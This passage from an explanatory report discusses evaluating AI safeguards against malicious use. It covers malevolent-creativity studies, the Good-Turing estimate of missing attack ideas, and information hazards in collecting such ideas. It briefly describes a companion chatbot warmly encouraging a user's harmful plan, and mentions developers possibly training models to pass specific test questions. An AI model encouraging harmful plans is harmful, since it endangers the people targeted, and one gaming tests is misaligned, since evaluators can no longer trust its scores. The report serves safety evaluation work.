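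In the newest study, *Self-Reports of Past Malevolent Behavior and Narcissism as Predictors of Malevolent Creativity*, Ceballos, Sweet and Westerberg (2026) gave 248 American undergraduates the neighbour story with no time limit. The total score correlated with self-reported behaviour at 0.18, near the bottom of the range. Self-reported behaviour, personality, age, sex and how provoked people felt together explained only about 9 percent of the variation.

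The main analysis also left out the students who would most interest someone looking for rare, dangerous people: six with unusually high scores and one who reported an unusual amount of malicious behaviour. This is normal practice, because a few extreme people can distort an average, and the team ran a second analysis that put the six back with the most extreme scores trimmed.

#### Prisoners and prison officers

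*Criminal Genius or Everyday Villain?*, by Perchtold-Stefan, Szabó and colleagues, did test people with criminal records. It compared 140 inmates of a maximum-security prison in Romania with 122 police officers who worked in and around the prison and 106 other men. Each man saw six stories and had to give one idea for each.

| | Inmates | Officers | Other men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported malicious behaviour (0–52) | 9.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
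| Original harmful ideas on the test (0–6) | 0.95 | 1.46 | 1.06 |

The inmates reported the most malicious behaviour, but the officers scored higher on the test, perhaps because they pick up ideas from watching criminals. Education may also explain the gap in scores. About 90 percent of the officers had been to trade school or university, compared with 21 percent of the inmates, and the gap was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for age and education (p = 0.096). The stories were about neighbours and colleagues rather than crime, which may also have suited the officers better.

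About 23 percent of the men refused to suggest anything harmful, and the test scores exclude them. The refusal rate was roughly equal across the three groups. Among the officers and the other men, those who reported more malicious behaviour also scored higher on the test, but the inmates showed no significant link. The test seems to work worst in the group most like the people evaluators worry about, although inmates may differ from offenders who haven't been caught.

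To judge whether a panel of police officers can stand in for attackers, an evaluator needs to know how much the officers' ideas overlap with the inmates'. The officers have at least as many ideas, but the score only counts ideas, so two groups could get the same score without having any in common.

### From an idea to an act

Even a perfect sample of attackers' ideas would predict attacks poorly, because someone who has an idea still has to judge whether it would work, choose it over the alternatives and carry it out. Perchtold-Stefan et al. argue that research has concentrated on generating ideas and neglected these later steps, which determine whether anyone gets hurt. They cite estimates that 70 to 90 percent of creative ideas of all kinds never come to anything.

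Their own data show a large drop between thinking of revenge and intending to carry it out. After two revenge tests, they asked participants whether they would carry out their ideas in real life. Only 18.7 percent said yes in the first study and 7.1 percent in the second. In the first study, those who said no had scored higher on the test than those who said yes. The exact figures mean little because they come from a single yes-or-no question to students about hypothetical wrongs, but their direction is a reason to be cautious about treating inventiveness as a sign of danger.

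In a separate set of studies, participants thought of ways to damage a rival university's reputation and then rated how much they wanted to carry out their plans. Correlations between malevolent creativity and this desire to act ranged from −0.10 to 0.29. Laboratory studies can't go much further, because researchers can't ethically encourage people to carry out harmful plans. Perchtold-Stefan and her co-authors think games and virtual reality might partly overcome this limit.

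A chatbot might therefore do more damage by making someone more likely to act on a harmful idea than by supplying the idea. The researchers think other people's approval can help turn a harmful idea into an act, and that a lack of pushback may be enough. A chatbot that responds warmly to a plan, as Chail's companion chatbot did, could have that effect without adding anything original.

### Estimating what a list leaves out

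An evaluator who has collected a few hundred ideas will want to know how much is missing. Statisticians have a simple answer, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking. Sort the ideas into kinds and count the kinds that came up exactly once. Then:

chance that the next idea is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ number of ideas collected

Suppose people have contributed 200 ideas, and 30 kinds came up only once. The estimated chance that the next person's idea will be of a new kind is 30/200, or 15 percent. If we removed one of the 200 ideas at random, there would be a 15 percent chance that its kind didn't appear among the other 199, and the next person's idea is in much the same position as the one removed.

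The 15 percent is an estimate of the share of future ideas that would belong to missing kinds. It doesn't show how many kinds are missing, which could be two fairly common ones or hundreds of very rare ones. If 12 other kinds came up exactly twice, a rough 95 percent range for the true share would be 8 to 22 percent.

The estimate depends heavily on how finely ideas are sorted into kinds. With very fine distinctions, almost every idea is unique and the estimate approaches 100 percent, whereas with only five broad categories, each soon comes up twice and the estimate falls to zero. A developer could therefore make a test look complete by using broad categories, without collecting any more ideas.

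The formula assumes that each idea is a separate draw, but in a group discussion people avoid repeating what someone has just said. Most kinds of idea will then come up only once, making the list look less complete than it is. Paying for successful attacks makes the list look more complete than it is, because testers repeat themselves. The revenge test avoids the first problem because participants write alone, although one person's ideas are still related to each other. Its raters judged originality subjectively instead of counting how often each idea came up, so their scores can't be used in the formula.

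#### When the sample comes from the wrong people

The formula's most serious limitation is that it applies only to the next idea from the same source. Suppose engineers contribute 1,000 ideas and 20 kinds come up only once. The formula estimates a 2 percent chance that the next idea will be of a new kind, so the list looks nearly complete. But if 30 percent of attackers' ideas are of kinds that no engineer would think of, the next attacker's idea has at least a 30 percent chance of being missing from the list. Another 10,000 ideas from engineers would push the estimate closer to zero without reducing that 30 percent.

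Adjusting the engineers' answers can't fix this. A pollster who interviews too few young people can give their answers more weight, but not if he interviewed none. To learn the 30 percent figure, an evaluator would need a separate sample of attackers' ideas to compare with the list.

Past cases provide a sample of ideas from roughly the right people, but it is small. If a collection held 12 plots and six kinds of AI use each appeared only once, evaluators would estimate that half of future plots will involve a kind not yet seen, with a very wide margin of error. They could collect far more ideas from people less like the attackers, but a low estimate of unseen kinds is reassuring only if the sample resembles the attackers.

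The formula also gives every idea equal weight. A missing 2 percent might be harmless variations or might include the one method that could kill thousands. If most of the expected harm comes from rare events, a list could cover 98 percent of ideas and still miss most of the danger.

### The danger of collecting ideas

A good collection of harmful ideas would also be useful to an attacker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The hazard grows with the quality of the work, because a tested prototype shows that a method works, while a vague scenario reveals little. Vehicle attacks, for example, became common only after someone had shown how deadly they could be. By that reasoning, the results of a programme like Improv need more protection than a novelist's notes.

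Inventive ideas may also spread more widely. In a pilot study by Perchtold-Stefan et al., people rated inventive acts of everyday aggression as funnier than ordinary ones and were more willing to share them on social media. Only 21 people took part, and a larger study is under way.

Researchers and governments have limited the hazard in several ways, one of which is to study something less dangerous. The revenge test uses petty wrongs, and the Active Site trial measured laboratory skills with a harmless virus. This protects the public well, but the less the substitute resembles the real danger, the less anyone can infer from it.

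Evaluators can also publish results without the material behind them. Tech Against Terrorism reported refusal rates for broad subjects such as explosives and edged weapons, and the Government Accountability Office withheld the details of the attack plans it obtained. Readers can learn that a safeguard failed without learning how, but they have to trust the testers' judgement of how serious the failure was.

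Governments have mostly relied on secrecy. After the trade paper Daily Variety reported on the Hollywood sessions in October 2001, the USC Institute for Creative Technologies stopped allowing publication of its spokesman's name and its address, according to The Pitch's *Reel War*. But the existence of the sessions remained public, and the institute's website lists *Hollywood Think Tank Helping Army* (2001), a notice of an Associated Press article about them.

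The United States is taking a similar approach to AI. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Besides improving safety, secrecy prevents developers from training models to pass the specific test questions. But Hadley wants specialists in terrorism, fraud and child abuse to test models to common standards and publish their findings, partly because developers now measure safety privately and don't have to release the results. Classifying the list of questions makes it safer from attackers but also hides it from most of the outsiders who might notice what is missing.
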